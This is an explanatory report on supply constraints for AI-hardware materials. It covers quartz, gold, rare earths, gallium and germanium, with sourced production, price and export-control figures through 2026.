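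Wafers showed no sign of a general shortage in 2025. Shipments grew 5.8 percent while revenue fell 1.2 percent to $11.4 billion (SEMI, 2026), so the average price per square inch fell almost 7 percent. At the average price, a 300 mm wafer would have cost about $96. Demand has since risen faster, and SEMI attributes much of the growth to AI.

China may make it harder to build polysilicon plants elsewhere. In October 2026, it proposed banning exports of the technology for large-scale fluidized-bed production, which grows polysilicon grains in a stream of gas and uses less energy than the older Siemens process. The proposal, described in AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026), would also cover methods for making some thin wafers. Under Announcement 48 of China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), the rules would extend to the key equipment for these technologies,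 and exporters already have to register such transfers in advance. China aims to protect its position in solar manufacturing and keep the technology out of sensitive uses. Since the Siemens process is widely available outside China, the ban would probably raise the cost of new plants rather than prevent them.

### High-purity quartz

The quartz in the crucibles is the raw material most likely to cause supply problems. Molten silicon slowly dissolves the inner wall of a crucible, so any impurities in the quartz can pass into the crystal. Crucible makers therefore need quartz far purer than the rock that goes into a smelter.

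According to Goodin's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026), high-purity quartz contains less than 100 parts per million of impurities, and the best grades contain less than 10. The United States is probably the largest producer. Its two producers both work around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where they extract the quartz from rock that also yields feldspar and mica. At least one sends its product abroad for further processing.

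Nobody publishes reliable figures for world output. USGS puts American output at 200,000 tons in 2024 and 100,000 in 2025. But it rounds to the nearest 100,000 tons to protect the two companies' data, so the actual drop could have been small.

Hurricane Helene shut down both companies at Spruce Pine on September 26, 2024. The storm did only minor damage to their operations, and they resumed shipments and returned to full capacity in October, after a stoppage of five weeks at most (Goodin 2025). The top price for the best grades fell from $17,000 per ton in 2024 to $12,000 in 2025, when solar demand was weak, so the interruption did not cause a lasting shortage. A year-long stoppage would be much more serious, because most uses of this quartz have no good substitute.

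Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia also produce high-purity quartz. In April 2025, China announced that it had found more than 35 million tons in Henan and Xinjiang. In the first tests, this quartz reached a purity of 99.995 to 99.998 percent. That leaves 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, at least twice as much as in Spruce Pine quartz. Better processing might close part of that gap. Even at its present purity, the Chinese quartz could ease a shortage if solar manufacturers used it and left more of the purest quartz to chipmakers.

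Manufacturers can also grow quartz crystals artificially. This cultured quartz costs about $200 per kilogram, roughly 17 times as much as the most expensive natural grade, so hardly anyone uses it for crucibles. Chipmakers could probably bear the cost in an emergency. If a crucible contained 50 kilograms of quartz and yielded 1,000 wafers, the switch would add about $9 to the cost of each wafer, around a tenth of its price. Supply is a bigger obstacle, because the United States imported only about 70 tons of cultured quartz for electronics in 2025, and suppliers would need time to increase production to thousands of tons.

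Trade restrictions have also begun to affect quartz. China has controlled some quartz exports since late 2024, and exporters must tell the government who will use the material and for what. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* cited a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that customs checks were delaying quartz and germanium products bound for Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Some buyers had lost orders while they waited. The delays began in 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China reportedly delays germanium, quartz clearances, impacting Taiwan optics and aerospace suppliers*.

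The delays appear to be selective. Nikkei's sources worked for companies in optics, aerospace and chipmaking equipment, which use quartz for lenses and for parts that must withstand heat and corrosive gases. None worked for a wafer maker. Chinese controls cannot stop shipments from Spruce Pine to crucible makers in other countries, but they could delay new chip factories by holding up parts for their machines.

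## Could gold run short?

A gold shortage is unlikely to stop anyone from making chips, because electronics manufacturers buy only about 5 percent of the gold sold each year and can usually afford to pay more than jewelers can. Gold is still far rarer than silicon, and mines have barely raised their output since 2018, even though the price has more than tripled.

### What gold does in electronics

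According to USGS's *Gold Statistics and Information*, gold became an essential industrial metal largely because of its conductivity and resistance to corrosion. Corrosion resistance matters more, since copper conducts electricity about a third better and costs a tiny fraction as much, but forms an oxide in air that can spoil an electrical contact.

Manufacturers therefore plate connector pins with gold, usually about a micrometer thick or less. They also put an even thinner layer of gold on the nickel-plated pads of many circuit boards, so the pads still take solder after months in storage.

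Gold also goes into bond wires, which link a chip to the package around it. These wires are typically about 25 micrometers thick, roughly a third the width of a human hair. A machine melts the end of the wire into a ball, presses the ball onto a metal pad on the chip with heat and ultrasound, and attaches the other end to the package. Gold suits this process because it is soft and the molten ball doesn't oxidize. The main die of an A100 has no bond wires, since it lies face down on small solder bumps. This helps explain why the whole module contains so little gold.

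### Who buys gold

The World Gold Council, a trade association of gold miners, publishes estimates of supply and demand every quarter. The table's 2025 figures come from the council's *Groundbreaking year for gold*, except for mine output, which is the council's revised estimate as reported in *Gold* (Redward, 2026). The quarterly figures come from *Gold demand remains near record highs as central bank buying surges 42%* (Christensen, 2026).

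| | 2025, tons | Third quarter of 2026, tons |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply** | | |
| Mine output | 3,817 | 1,071 |
| Recycled gold | 1,404 | 314 |
| **Demand** | | |
| Electronics | 270 | 72 |
| Dentistry and other industry | 52 | 13 |
| Jewelry | 1,542 | 313 |
| Bars and coins | 1,374 | 268 |
| Gold-backed investment funds | 801 | 211 |
| Central banks | 863 | 321 |

USGS puts mine output in 2025 much lower, at about 3,300 tons. Part of the gap probably comes from small-scale mining, which is hard to count. On either estimate, electronics used 7 or 8 percent of mine output. In the third quarter of 2026, central banks bought more than four times as much gold as electronics firms did, and China's central bank alone bought 63 tons.

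So far, AI has changed which devices gold goes into more than it has changed the total. AI servers need more gold for cooling and durability, according to the World Gold Council's *Global AI infrastructure deployment continued to support industrial gold demand*. But electronics used no more gold in 2025 than in 2024. *AI boom fails to lift gold demand, WGC says* (McBride, September 2026) reported that AI had yet to raise the technology sector's total demand, because manufacturers were trying to use less of the expensive metal. High prices for memory chips, which AI data centers buy in large quantities, have also hurt sales of phones and laptops.

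Electronics used 5 percent more gold in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the most in any quarter since late 2017. The council still expects the technology sector's demand to stay fairly level.

### The gold above ground

People lose very little of the gold they mine. About a decade ago, EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* estimated that about 2 percent of all the gold ever mined was unaccounted for. The World Gold Council's *Demand and supply* estimates that the accumulated stock was 224,200 tons at the end of September 2026. At the latest quarterly rate, electronics uses 288 tons a year, so the stock would cover almost 780 years of that use.

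Most gold owners would not sell at today's price. Jewelry makes up 98,700 tons of the stock, and central banks hold another 39,300 tons as reserves. Gold-backed funds, whose investors can sell at any time, hold about 4,300 tons, enough for 15 years of electronics use.

A government would also find it hard to cut off the supply. The five leading mining countries accounted for only 41 percent of output in 2025 (Sheaffer, *Gold*, 2026). The largest mine, Muruntau in Uzbekistan, produced 65 tons in 2024, less than 2 percent of the world total.

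### Mine output and the price

The table shows the gold price beside the World Gold Council's estimates of mine output from before the recent revision. The 2018 price is from USGS's *Gold* (2021), the next two are from Sheaffer, and the last is from the council.

| Year | Average price, dollars per ounce | Mine output, tons |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,272 | 3,658 |
| 2023 | 1,945 | 3,641 |
| 2024 | 2,388 | 3,645 |
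| 2025 | 3,431 | 3,672 |

Between 2018 and 2025, the price of gold rose 170 percent (it roughly doubled after inflation), while output rose 0.4 percent. The revised data show somewhat faster growth, with output up 2 percent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, output was 3 percent higher than a year earlier.

Miners have a strong reason to produce more. Their average cost was $1,785 per ounce in early 2026, less than half the price, according to the World Gold Council's *Supply* (2026). But new mines take a long time to build. The World Gold Council's *You asked, we answered* (2026) article on whether production is peaking found that output lags the price by at least six years as a result. If that pattern holds, the price surge of 2024 and 2025 will raise output mainly in the 2030s. Even then the increase may be modest, because companies are making fewer large discoveries and old mines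 are running out.

Output also responds slowly when the price falls. From 1996 to 2001, the price fell 30 percent while world output grew 14 percent, according to USGS's *Gold Statistics*. Companies were presumably finishing mines they had planned when gold was worth more.

Recycling may respond to price faster than mining, since anyone can sell an old necklace. A second article in the council's series, *You asked, we answered* (2026), argues that it is far more responsive, but recent figures only weakly support this. Recycled supply grew 3 percent in 2025, while the dollar price rose 67 percent over the year. In the second quarter of 2026, recycled supply fell 6 percent from a year earlier, although gold cost 37 percent more. The council thinks that sellers react mainly to price changes from one quarter to the next, and that many are now waiting for the price to recover. Limits on refinery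 capacity and financing also constrained European buyers of old jewelry in early 2026.

### Paying more and using less

When supply hardly grows, electronics firms can get more gold only if other buyers take less. Jewelry buyers readily cut back. Their purchases fell by 345 tons in 2025, more than the whole electronics industry used, while that industry's own use held steady. Most of the gold they gave up went to investors, who are harder to outbid because some of them buy precisely when the price is rising.

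AI hardware makers would hardly notice a higher gold price. Gold averaged $4,262 per ounce, or $137 per gram, in the third quarter of 2026, according to 财经网's *世界黄金协会发布的2026年三季度《全球黄金需求趋势》报告* (2026). At that price, the 0.04 grams in an A100 cost about $5.50. A server with eight A100s would hold about $210 worth of gold, and such servers have sold for well over $100,000.

In cheap chips, however, gold can be a large part of the cost. Two millimeters of 25-micrometer gold wire weigh about 19 millionths of a gram and cost a quarter of a cent. A chip with 200 such wires would contain about 50 cents of gold, a quarter of its price if it sells for two dollars.

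That is why the makers of ordinary chips led the switch to copper wire. Engineers had worked on copper bonding since the 1980s, but copper is harder than gold and can crack the pad beneath it, and the molten ball oxidizes in air. Gold averaged only about $270 per ounce in 2001, so companies had little reason to take the risk. After the price passed $1,000 late that decade, chip-packaging companies adopted copper on a large scale. They adjusted the pressure, surrounded the ball with a protective gas and often used copper wire thinly coated with palladium to prevent oxidation. They could convert many existing machines, so the change took years rather than decades.

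Electronics used 328 tons of gold in 2010 and 249 tons in 2023, according to ThePrint's *AI revolution drives surge in gold demand for smartphones, autonomous vehicles*, which cites the World Gold Council. That is a 24 percent fall, during a period when yearly shipments of silicon wafers grew by about a third. The switch to copper wire explains only part of it. Manufacturers also thinned their plating and redesigned products to need less gold, and some moved to thinner gold wire. Reducing the wire's diameter from 25 to 18 micrometers saves almost half the gold.

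Gold is hard to replace in some uses. It is still standard in many radio chips, satellite parts and car headlamps, where joints have to survive heat and vibration, according to the World Gold Council's *Electronics demand remained resilient thanks to AI strength*. Circuit board makers tend to reduce the gold in particular places instead of removing it. Optical communications is another growing use, according to the World Gold Council's *Demand for gold in the technology sector held broadly steady in Q4*. AI servers depend on many such parts, and a bad contact can idle a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so server makers have little reason to take that risk to save a few dollars of gold.

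### Gold from old hardware

The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* (2024) counted 62 million tons of electronic waste in 2022 and found records of proper collection and recycling for only 22 percent. Some of the rest goes to informal workshops that strip gold from circuit boards with acid or cyanide, so nobody knows exactly how much gold people recover.

Most of the losses happen before the waste reaches a modern smelter, which can recover more than 95 percent of the gold. The smelter melts circuit boards together with copper, and the gold dissolves in the molten metal. Electrolytic refining then separates out the copper, leaving the gold, silver and palladium in a sludge at the bottom of the tank.

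Old computers contain far more gold per ton than the rock at many gold mines, which has only a gram or two. The A100 has 0.04 grams in 1.5 kilograms, or about 27 grams per ton, and the standard server, with 1.2 grams, has about 76 grams per ton. Old machines are also easier to collect from data centers than from households, because an operator may retire thousands of identical machines at once.

Recycling can't meet rapidly growing demand, however. If servers last five years and yearly sales grow tenfold in that time, recovering every gram of gold from the retired machines would meet only a tenth of that demand.

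### A hundred times as much hardware

Building 10 million accelerators a year, about three times Nvidia's sales in the year to September 2024, would take about 1.9 tons of gold if each resembled an A100 and every eight shared a standard server. Building a hundred times as many would take 190 tons, or about 5 percent of mine output. The World Gold Council's price model links a 25-ton change in supply to a price change of about 1 percent. If extra demand has the same effect as lost supply, using 190 tons would raise the price by about 8 percent.

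This estimate could be far too low, because it leaves out network equipment and factory losses and relies on an uncertain measurement of the gold in the A100. A more pessimistic estimate starts from the council's totals, which show that electronics now uses gold at a rate about 40 tons a year higher than in 2023. If AI hardware accounted for all 40 tons, a hundredfold increase would take 4,000 tons a year, slightly more than all the world's mines produce. That figure is probably too high, since cars and satellites also contributed to the rise, though falling use in phones may hide some of AI's share.

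The hardware could still be built even if it needed 4,000 tons of gold a year. Investors and central banks hold about 101,700 tons, enough for 25 years, but the price would have to rise a lot before they sold that much. The pessimistic estimate implies four grams of gold per accelerator. At five times the present price, that gold would cost about $2,700, a small part of the price of a leading accelerator, which is tens of thousands of dollars. Manufacturers would also start replacing gold long before its price rose that far.

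Silver and palladium, the obvious substitutes for gold, have different limits. Silver is mostly a by-product of lead, zinc, copper and gold mining. *Silver* (Hartingh, 2026) reports that the world used 35,700 tons in 2025 and mined only 26,000, with recycling and stocks making up the difference. AI hardware would add little to demand. A billion A100s a year, at 0.55 grams of silver each, would need 550 tons, about 2 percent of mine output.

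Palladium has the tightest supply of the three. *Mineral Basic Statistics*, tas's compilation of USGS data, lists mine production of only about 190 tons in 2025. A billion A100s would contain 200 tons. Replacing all the gold in electronics with the same volume of palladium would take about 170 tons, so palladium works as a thin coating on copper wire but not as a general replacement for gold. Most palladium now goes into the exhaust systems of gasoline cars, and electric cars don't need it. When palladium's price soared around 2000, capacitor makers switched many of their products to nickel.

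## What limits the supply of rare earths?

The main limits are the capacity of the chemical plants that separate rare earths from one another and the export rules of China, where most of those plants are. Mining limits supply less, though good ore is hard to find for a few of the heavier elements. Rare earth buyers also have no above-ground stock comparable to the huge one that gold buyers can draw on.

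The 17 rare earths are scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides, which run from lanthanum to lutetium in the periodic table. The industry calls the first few lanthanides "light" and the later ones, along with yttrium, "heavy". Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium go into magnets. These four account for over 90 percent of the value of rare-earth compounds, according to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper for the British defense institute RUSI.

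### What computing uses them for

Hard disks contain magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, usually with praseodymium replacing some of the neodymium. A current in a coil next to the magnets swings the arm that reads the disk. Many fans and cooling pumps have similar magnets in their motors. Heat weakens these magnets, so makers of car motors add dysprosium or terbium, but disks and fans run cool enough to need little of either. Five grams of neodymium oxide, roughly enough for the magnets in one large hard disk, cost only 37 cents at the average 2025 price in Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026).

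Chip factories use rare earths too. In a lithography machine, which projects circuit patterns onto wafers, motors with strong rare-earth magnets position the wafer to within a few nanometers. Other machines polish the wafer flat between steps, often with a slurry of cerium oxide. Etching machines carve the wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also wears away the machine's parts. Particles that flake off can ruin chips, so toolmakers coat some parts with yttrium oxide (王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*).

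A coating 0.15 millimeters thick on a square meter of parts contains about 750 grams of yttrium oxide. In November 2026, that much would have cost about $860 in Europe and $7 in China. An etching machine costs millions of dollars, so its maker can afford either price if yttrium oxide is available.

The logic die itself contains little or no rare earth. Some manufacturers add an extremely thin film of lanthanum oxide to transistors to adjust the voltage at which they switch. Even if such a film were a nanometer thick and covered the whole main die of an A100, it would weigh about five micrograms.

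### Why separation is the narrow step

A mine produces a concentrate that contains all the rare earths in its ore. A plant treats the concentrate with acid or alkali and dissolves the rare earths together in water. It then has to separate them, but their atoms are almost the same size and usually carry the same charge in solution, so no simple reaction isolates just one.

Solvent extraction uses the small differences that remain between the rare earths. The plant stirs the solution with an oily liquid containing a compound that binds heavier rare earths slightly more strongly. When the stirring stops, the oil floats to the top, carrying a slightly larger share of the heavier elements than of the lighter ones. The plant repeats this in a long row of tanks, with the oil flowing one way and the solution the other, so that each tank separates the elements further.

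Chemists describe the difficulty with a separation factor:

β = (A/B in the oil) ÷ (A/B in the water)

where A and B are the amounts of two elements. For neighbors such as neodymium and praseodymium, β is often around 1.5, so each ideal step raises the ratio of A to B by half. If the plant starts with equal amounts and wants A to be 99.9 percent pure, it needs a ratio of 999 to 1. That takes ln 999 ÷ ln 1.5, or just over 17 steps, and purifying B takes about as many again. Real plants need several times more, because they keep sending part of the product back through the row to improve the split. Since a plant has to repeat this for one group of elements after another, the full separation can involve hundreds of stages.

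In the 1970s, the chemist Xu Guangxian developed a theory for designing plants that separate mixtures of more than ten elements. Jamestown Foundation's *An Economic Assessment of China's Rare Earth Policy* credits the theory with helping Chinese output grow from just over 1,000 tons in 1978 to 11,860 tons in 1986. Companies outside China still lack some of the necessary data and practical experience, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. There are also few equipment suppliers outside China, and delivery can take several years. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* reports that China banned exports of its processing and refining technology in 2023.

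A mine helps little without a separation plant. The United States has long had one of the world's largest rare-earth mines, Mountain Pass in California, but the mine's owner, MP Materials, sold concentrate to China until 2025. Waste is another difficulty, because many ores contain thorium and uranium, which end up in the residues.

### The balance problem

Miners can't dig up one rare earth without the others. The table shows what a mine would have to produce to get one ton of dysprosium from bastnaesite, the main ore at Mountain Pass. The shares are averages from Sanderson. The prices are 2025 averages for the oxides, and the dysprosium price is from Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). The values ignore the small difference in weight between an element and its oxide.

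| Element | Share of rare earths in the ore | Tons per ton of dysprosium | Dollars per kilogram | Value, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | 49% | 1,630 | 1.71 | 2.8 |
| Lanthanum | 33% | 1,100 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| Neodymium | 12% | 400 | 73 | 29 |
| Praseodymium | 4.3% | 140 | 74 | 11 |
| Dysprosium | 0.03% | 1 | 239 | 0.2 |

Cerium and lanthanum make up 82 percent of the weight of this mine's rare earths but only 9 percent of the value. If every mine expanded to meet demand for dysprosium, cerium and lanthanum prices would fall further. A tenfold rise in the price of dysprosium would raise this mine's revenue by only about 5 percent. The supply of dysprosium from such ores therefore depends almost entirely on demand for neodymium and praseodymium.

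Some other ores contain more dysprosium. Monazite has 20 times as much, so each ton of dysprosium comes with only 72 tons of cerium and 33 tons of lanthanum. The best sources are certain clays in southern China and Southeast Asia. Miners pump chemicals into the ground to wash out the rare earths, which can badly pollute the water. China has shut most of its own clay mines because of the damage and illegal mining, and the deposits are depleted.

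China now depends on Myanmar for much of its heavy-rare-earth ore. In October 2024, the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel group, seized important mining areas there and then put a 20 percent levy on exports. The following March, shipments to China fell to just over 300 tons, 89 percent less than a year earlier. Shipments recovered quickly once the two sides began talks.

Because of the balance problem, miners have more cerium than they can sell, so computing is unlikely to run short of polishing powder. The supply of heavy rare earths for motors that run hot is much tighter.

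### Output and China's share

World mine output rose from 64,500 tons of rare-earth oxides in 1994 to 390,000 in 2025, an average of about 6 percent a year, according to USGS. The table gives the latest figures for the four largest producers, from Johnston.

| Country | 2024, tons | 2025, tons |
|---|---|---|
| China | 270,000 | 270,000 |
| United States | 45,500 | 51,000 |
| Australia | 29,000 | 29,000 |
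| Myanmar | 27,000 | 22,000 |
| World | 380,000 | 390,000 |

The Chinese figures are production quotas, which leave out illegal mining. China raised its mining quota from 255,000 tons in 2023 to 270,000 in 2024 but did not publish one for 2025, so its output may not really have been flat.

China's share of production grows at each step toward the finished magnet. In 2024, China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the sintered magnets, the strong type pressed and baked from powder. In 2005, it made only about half of the world's sintered magnets. The consultancy CRU puts China's share of separation capacity for heavy rare earths at about 99 percent.

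Refining is becoming less concentrated. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts the top refiner's share at 85 percent in 2025, down from over 90 percent in 2023, and projects 70 percent by 2035 if planned plants open on time. Existing and announced projects outside China could mine nearly 50,000 tons of rare earths a year by 2035, but separation capacity would stay under 40,000 tons and capacity for metals, alloys and magnets would be only about 18,000 tons, according to the IEA. Without more plants, some of the ore from new mines would still have to go to China for processing.

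### The price spike of 2010 and 2011

In September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat was in a collision in waters that both China and Japan claim. Shipments of rare earths from China to Japan then stopped, although China never acknowledged an embargo. China had also cut its export quotas for the rest of the world by 40 percent.

Dysprosium oxide rose from $91 per kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. Cerium rose from $4.15 in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, according to Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*. Miners usually have too much cerium, so a lack of ore can't explain the 36-fold rise in its price. Castilloux (2025), in *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction*, attributes the price rises partly to a clampdown on illegal production in China, along with speculation and panic buying.

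The high prices did not last. Gholz argues in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* that the embargo did limited damage because suppliers elsewhere could expand, China had trouble enforcing its restrictions and the market adjusted quickly. Japan cut its total rare-earth demand to 30 percent below the 2010 level. In 2011 it also put $250 million in loans and investment into Lynas, an Australian company with a mine in Australia and a separation plant in Malaysia. The United States, the European Union and Japan took China to the World Trade Organization in 2012 and won the final ruling in 2014.

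By 2025, dysprosium cost a tenth of its peak price, and cerium cost about 1 percent of its peak. Falling prices hurt the new producers. Molycorp, which had restarted the Mountain Pass mine during the boom, filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Since then, investors have been wary of building plants just because prices are high.

### China's export controls of 2025

In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and for magnets that contain some of them. Exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May. Magnet exports also dropped sharply, and some carmakers stopped production lines. China then granted more licenses, and its magnet exports for the whole year were higher than in 2024. As with quartz, exporters have to name the final user, so China learns where foreign companies are most dependent on it.

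On October 9, China announced much broader controls that added five elements and, for the first time, covered goods made outside China. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require foreign companies to get a Chinese license to export certain magnets, parts containing those magnets, and materials for coating chips if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. A $10,000 motor would reach that threshold with $10 of dysprosium oxide, about 42 grams at the average 2025 price.

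The notice also has terms for advanced chips. China would decide case by case on applications to export these items for:

- developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometers or smaller
- developing or making memory chips with 256 or more layers
- equipment and materials for making or testing such chips
- research on AI with potential military uses

The first category includes every leading AI accelerator, since even the A100 of 2020 is a 7-nanometer chip. A finished accelerator contains none of the listed magnets, so the rule would mainly affect chip factories, whose machines need magnets and coating materials. A delayed license for a replacement motor could idle a far more expensive machine.

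China suspended the October measures in November 2025, after President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea. The suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026, but the day before, China extended it to January 10, 2027, as part of its trade talks with the United States. According to AsiaOne, China gave no other details. The original suspension included Notice 61, so the chip terms are presumably still on hold.

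China never suspended the April controls, and it has tightened others. In January 2026, it banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they could strengthen Japan's military, after Japan's prime minister said her country would help defend Taiwan. In June, China put MP Materials and another American company, USA Rare Earth, on an export blacklist. *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, calls this the end of the truce, although China kept the October measures suspended.

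Yttrium has been the hardest of the controlled elements to get. In the first nine months of 2026, China sent Japan 18 tons of yttrium oxide, down from 887 tons a year earlier. Japan bought more from other countries, but its total imports still fell by about 70 percent to 294 tons. According to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, the White House announced in May that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium and other minerals. China shipped no yttrium oxide to the United States in May or June, and only partly resumed deliveries in July.

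Chipmakers have so far kept working. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said its production was unaffected, while two North American coating companies had to stop some of their work in February. Big manufacturers often keep stocks and can buy from several suppliers, which may explain much of the difference. Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes coating materials for chip machines and opened a sales office in China in April, said in August that it had no yttrium to spare for exports there.

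### Stockpiles, price floors and new plants

Stockpiles are the fastest way to relieve a shortage, but the public ones are small. For fiscal year 2025, the US government planned to buy up to 300 tons of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, 450 tons of magnet blocks, 60 tons of samarium-cobalt alloy and 1,100 tons of lanthanum. It had no stockpile of heavy rare earths, according to Johnston. The IEA estimates that all countries outside China could store a year's worth of their at-risk imports of magnet materials at a net operating cost of around $200 million. Japan keeps the size of its reserves secret.

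A price floor protects a new producer if China raises its quotas and prices fall. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. In March 2026, Lynas agreed to supply Japan with 5,000 tons of the same material a year, also for at least $110 per kilogram. Neodymium-praseodymium oxide averaged $69 per kilogram in 2025. At that price, a $110 floor on 5,000 tons would cost about $205 million a year. By February 2026, the price had risen above the American floor. Foreign magnet makers are also at a disadvantage because Chinese exporters get back the 13 percent sales tax on their raw materials and foreign buyers do not.

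New separation plants take longer. In August 2025, the US government lent MP Materials $150 million for a heavy-rare-earth plant at Mountain Pass. Lynas began separating heavy rare earths in Malaysia in 2025 and plans to process up to 5,000 tons of feedstock a year there, but it doesn't expect to make yttrium until 2028. The French company Solvay, which already has a separation plant, expects its first yttrium-bearing material from a Brazilian mine the same year. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide in November 2026, from a demonstration plant in Colorado. For a year or more, buyers of yttrium outside China will therefore still depend mainly on Chinese supply.

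Companies have announced much more magnet capacity than they have built. American projects could make up to 50,000 tons of magnets a year by 2030, compared with US imports of around 3,000 tons. Magnets are roughly 30 percent rare earths, so this output would contain about 15,000 tons of them. The IEA expects 18,000 tons from all countries outside China by 2035, so it probably doubts that all the American plants will open and run at full capacity.

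### How much is at risk?

The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including over $3 trillion of cars. The $6.5 trillion is the total value of products that depend on rare earths, and the loss would probably be much smaller. Rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, and manufacturers would try to find other suppliers, redesign their motors or use up stocks before they stopped making cars.

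David Kemp is more skeptical in *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat* (C3 Solutions, October 2026). He agrees that a supply disruption is a security concern, but he thinks China's dominance came mainly from specialization, domestic industrial policy and rising environmental costs in the West, and he finds little evidence of a long-standing plan to coerce other countries. He expects China to be restrained in using the minerals as a weapon, because doing so would forfeit the benefits for which it built the industry. He also notes that China imposed most of its controls in response to restrictions by the United States and its allies.

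The record since April 2025 partly supports him. China let magnet exports recover and has twice held back the October measures. But it has also kept yttrium scarce for more than a year, and its ban on exports to Japan followed a remark about Taiwan rather than a trade restriction. Yttrium oxide earns China little at $9 per kilogram, so China loses much less revenue by withholding it than by withholding magnets.

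Even a much smaller loss than the IEA's figure could justify some precautions. The IEA puts the investment needed to supply the rest of the world without China at about $60 billion over ten years, or $6 billion a year. If a full cutoff destroyed only 1 percent of the exposed production, it would cost $65 billion a year. The investment would then be worthwhile if it prevented a year-long cutoff with at least a 9 percent chance of happening in any given year. At a loss of 10 percent, a chance of about 1 percent would be enough. The 9 percent and 1 percent thresholds ignore the income from selling the rare earths and magnets, which would repay at least part of the investment.

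## Why is it hard to raise output of gallium, germanium and helium?

Companies rarely mine or drill for gallium, germanium or helium alone. Alumina refineries recover gallium from bauxite, zinc smelters and some coal processors recover germanium, and natural gas plants recover most of the world's helium. Output depends on how much ore or gas a company processes for its main product and whether it has the equipment to recover the byproduct. The ore contains plenty of gallium and germanium, but too few plants outside China recover them, and China restricts its exports. Helium supply is vulnerable because a third of it comes from Qatar.

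### What they do in AI hardware

Gallium nitride is used in transistors that convert electricity from one voltage to another. They switch faster than silicon transistors and lose less energy with each switch, so the coils and capacitors around them can be smaller.

Gallium, indium and germanium also go into optical links. Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers make the lasers from gallium arsenide for short links and from indium phosphide for longer ones. Fiber makers add germanium dioxide to the fiber's core so that it bends light more strongly than the surrounding glass and keeps the light from escaping. Some optical chips use a thin film of germanium to detect incoming light.

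Each wafer contains little gallium. A solid gallium arsenide wafer 150 millimeters across and 0.675 millimeters thick contains about 31 grams. Power chips need only a thin layer of gallium nitride on a silicon wafer. If the layer is five micrometers thick, a 200-millimeter wafer carries about 0.8 grams of gallium. At $2,400 per kilogram, a typical price outside China in May 2026, that gallium costs about $2, although growing the layer wastes some more. Chipmakers could pay much higher prices, but paying more doesn't help a buyer whose supplier can't get an export license.

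### How by-product supply works

A refinery makes alumina, the oxide that smelters turn into aluminum, by dissolving bauxite in hot caustic soda. About 70 percent of the bauxite's gallium dissolves too, according to AlCircle's *Gallium faces growing pressure as aluminium production shifts to recycling*. The refinery takes out the alumina and reuses the liquid, so the gallium builds up to 100 to 300 parts per million. A recovery unit can then extract it, often with a resin that binds it, and an electric current turns the gallium into metal. A refinery without such a unit makes just as much alumina, and its gallium ends up in the waste or as an impurity.

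A higher gallium price makes recovery units worth building even at refineries whose ore contains less gallium. The geologist Max Frenzel describes the limit in *An abundance of key elements*, using "supply potential" to mean the amount of a by-product that companies could profitably extract in a year from the ore they already mine. As the price rises, the supply potential approaches the total amount of the by-product in that ore, and further price increases add almost nothing. Output could grow past that point only if the by-product became about as valuable as the main metal, so that companies opened mines for it.

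A by-product's price can have little effect on mining. For example, a Tennessee zinc mine whose ore contains germanium has been idle since November 2023, even though the average European price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 per kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025 (Tolcin, *Germanium*).

### How much gallium is in the world's bauxite?

The world produced 150 million tons of alumina in 2025, 93 million of them in China, according to *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026). A ton of alumina generally takes two tons of bauxite. The table combines these figures with the average gallium content of bauxite, 50 grams per ton, and the share of that gallium that dissolves, 70 percent. The last row gives actual gallium output in 2025, nearly all of it from bauxite (Schnebele, *Gallium*).

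| | China | Rest of the world | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumina output, million tons | 93 | 57 | 150 |
| Bauxite needed, million tons | 186 | 114 | 300 |
| Gallium in the bauxite, tons | 9,300 | 5,700 | 15,000 |
| Gallium that dissolves, tons | 6,500 | 4,000 | 10,500 |
| Gallium output, tons | 900 | 9 | 900 |

The world recovers less than a tenth of the gallium that its alumina refineries dissolve. This estimate is rough because a ton of bauxite can contain 20 to 80 grams of gallium, which would put the dissolved amount between 4,200 and 16,800 tons. The estimate also assumes that refineries use two tons of bauxite per ton of alumina, or 300 million tons in total, which may be too low. Companies mined 440 million tons of bauxite in 2025, and about 85 percent of bauxite goes to alumina, according to USGS's *Bauxite and Alumina Statistics and Information*. That would be 374 million tons.

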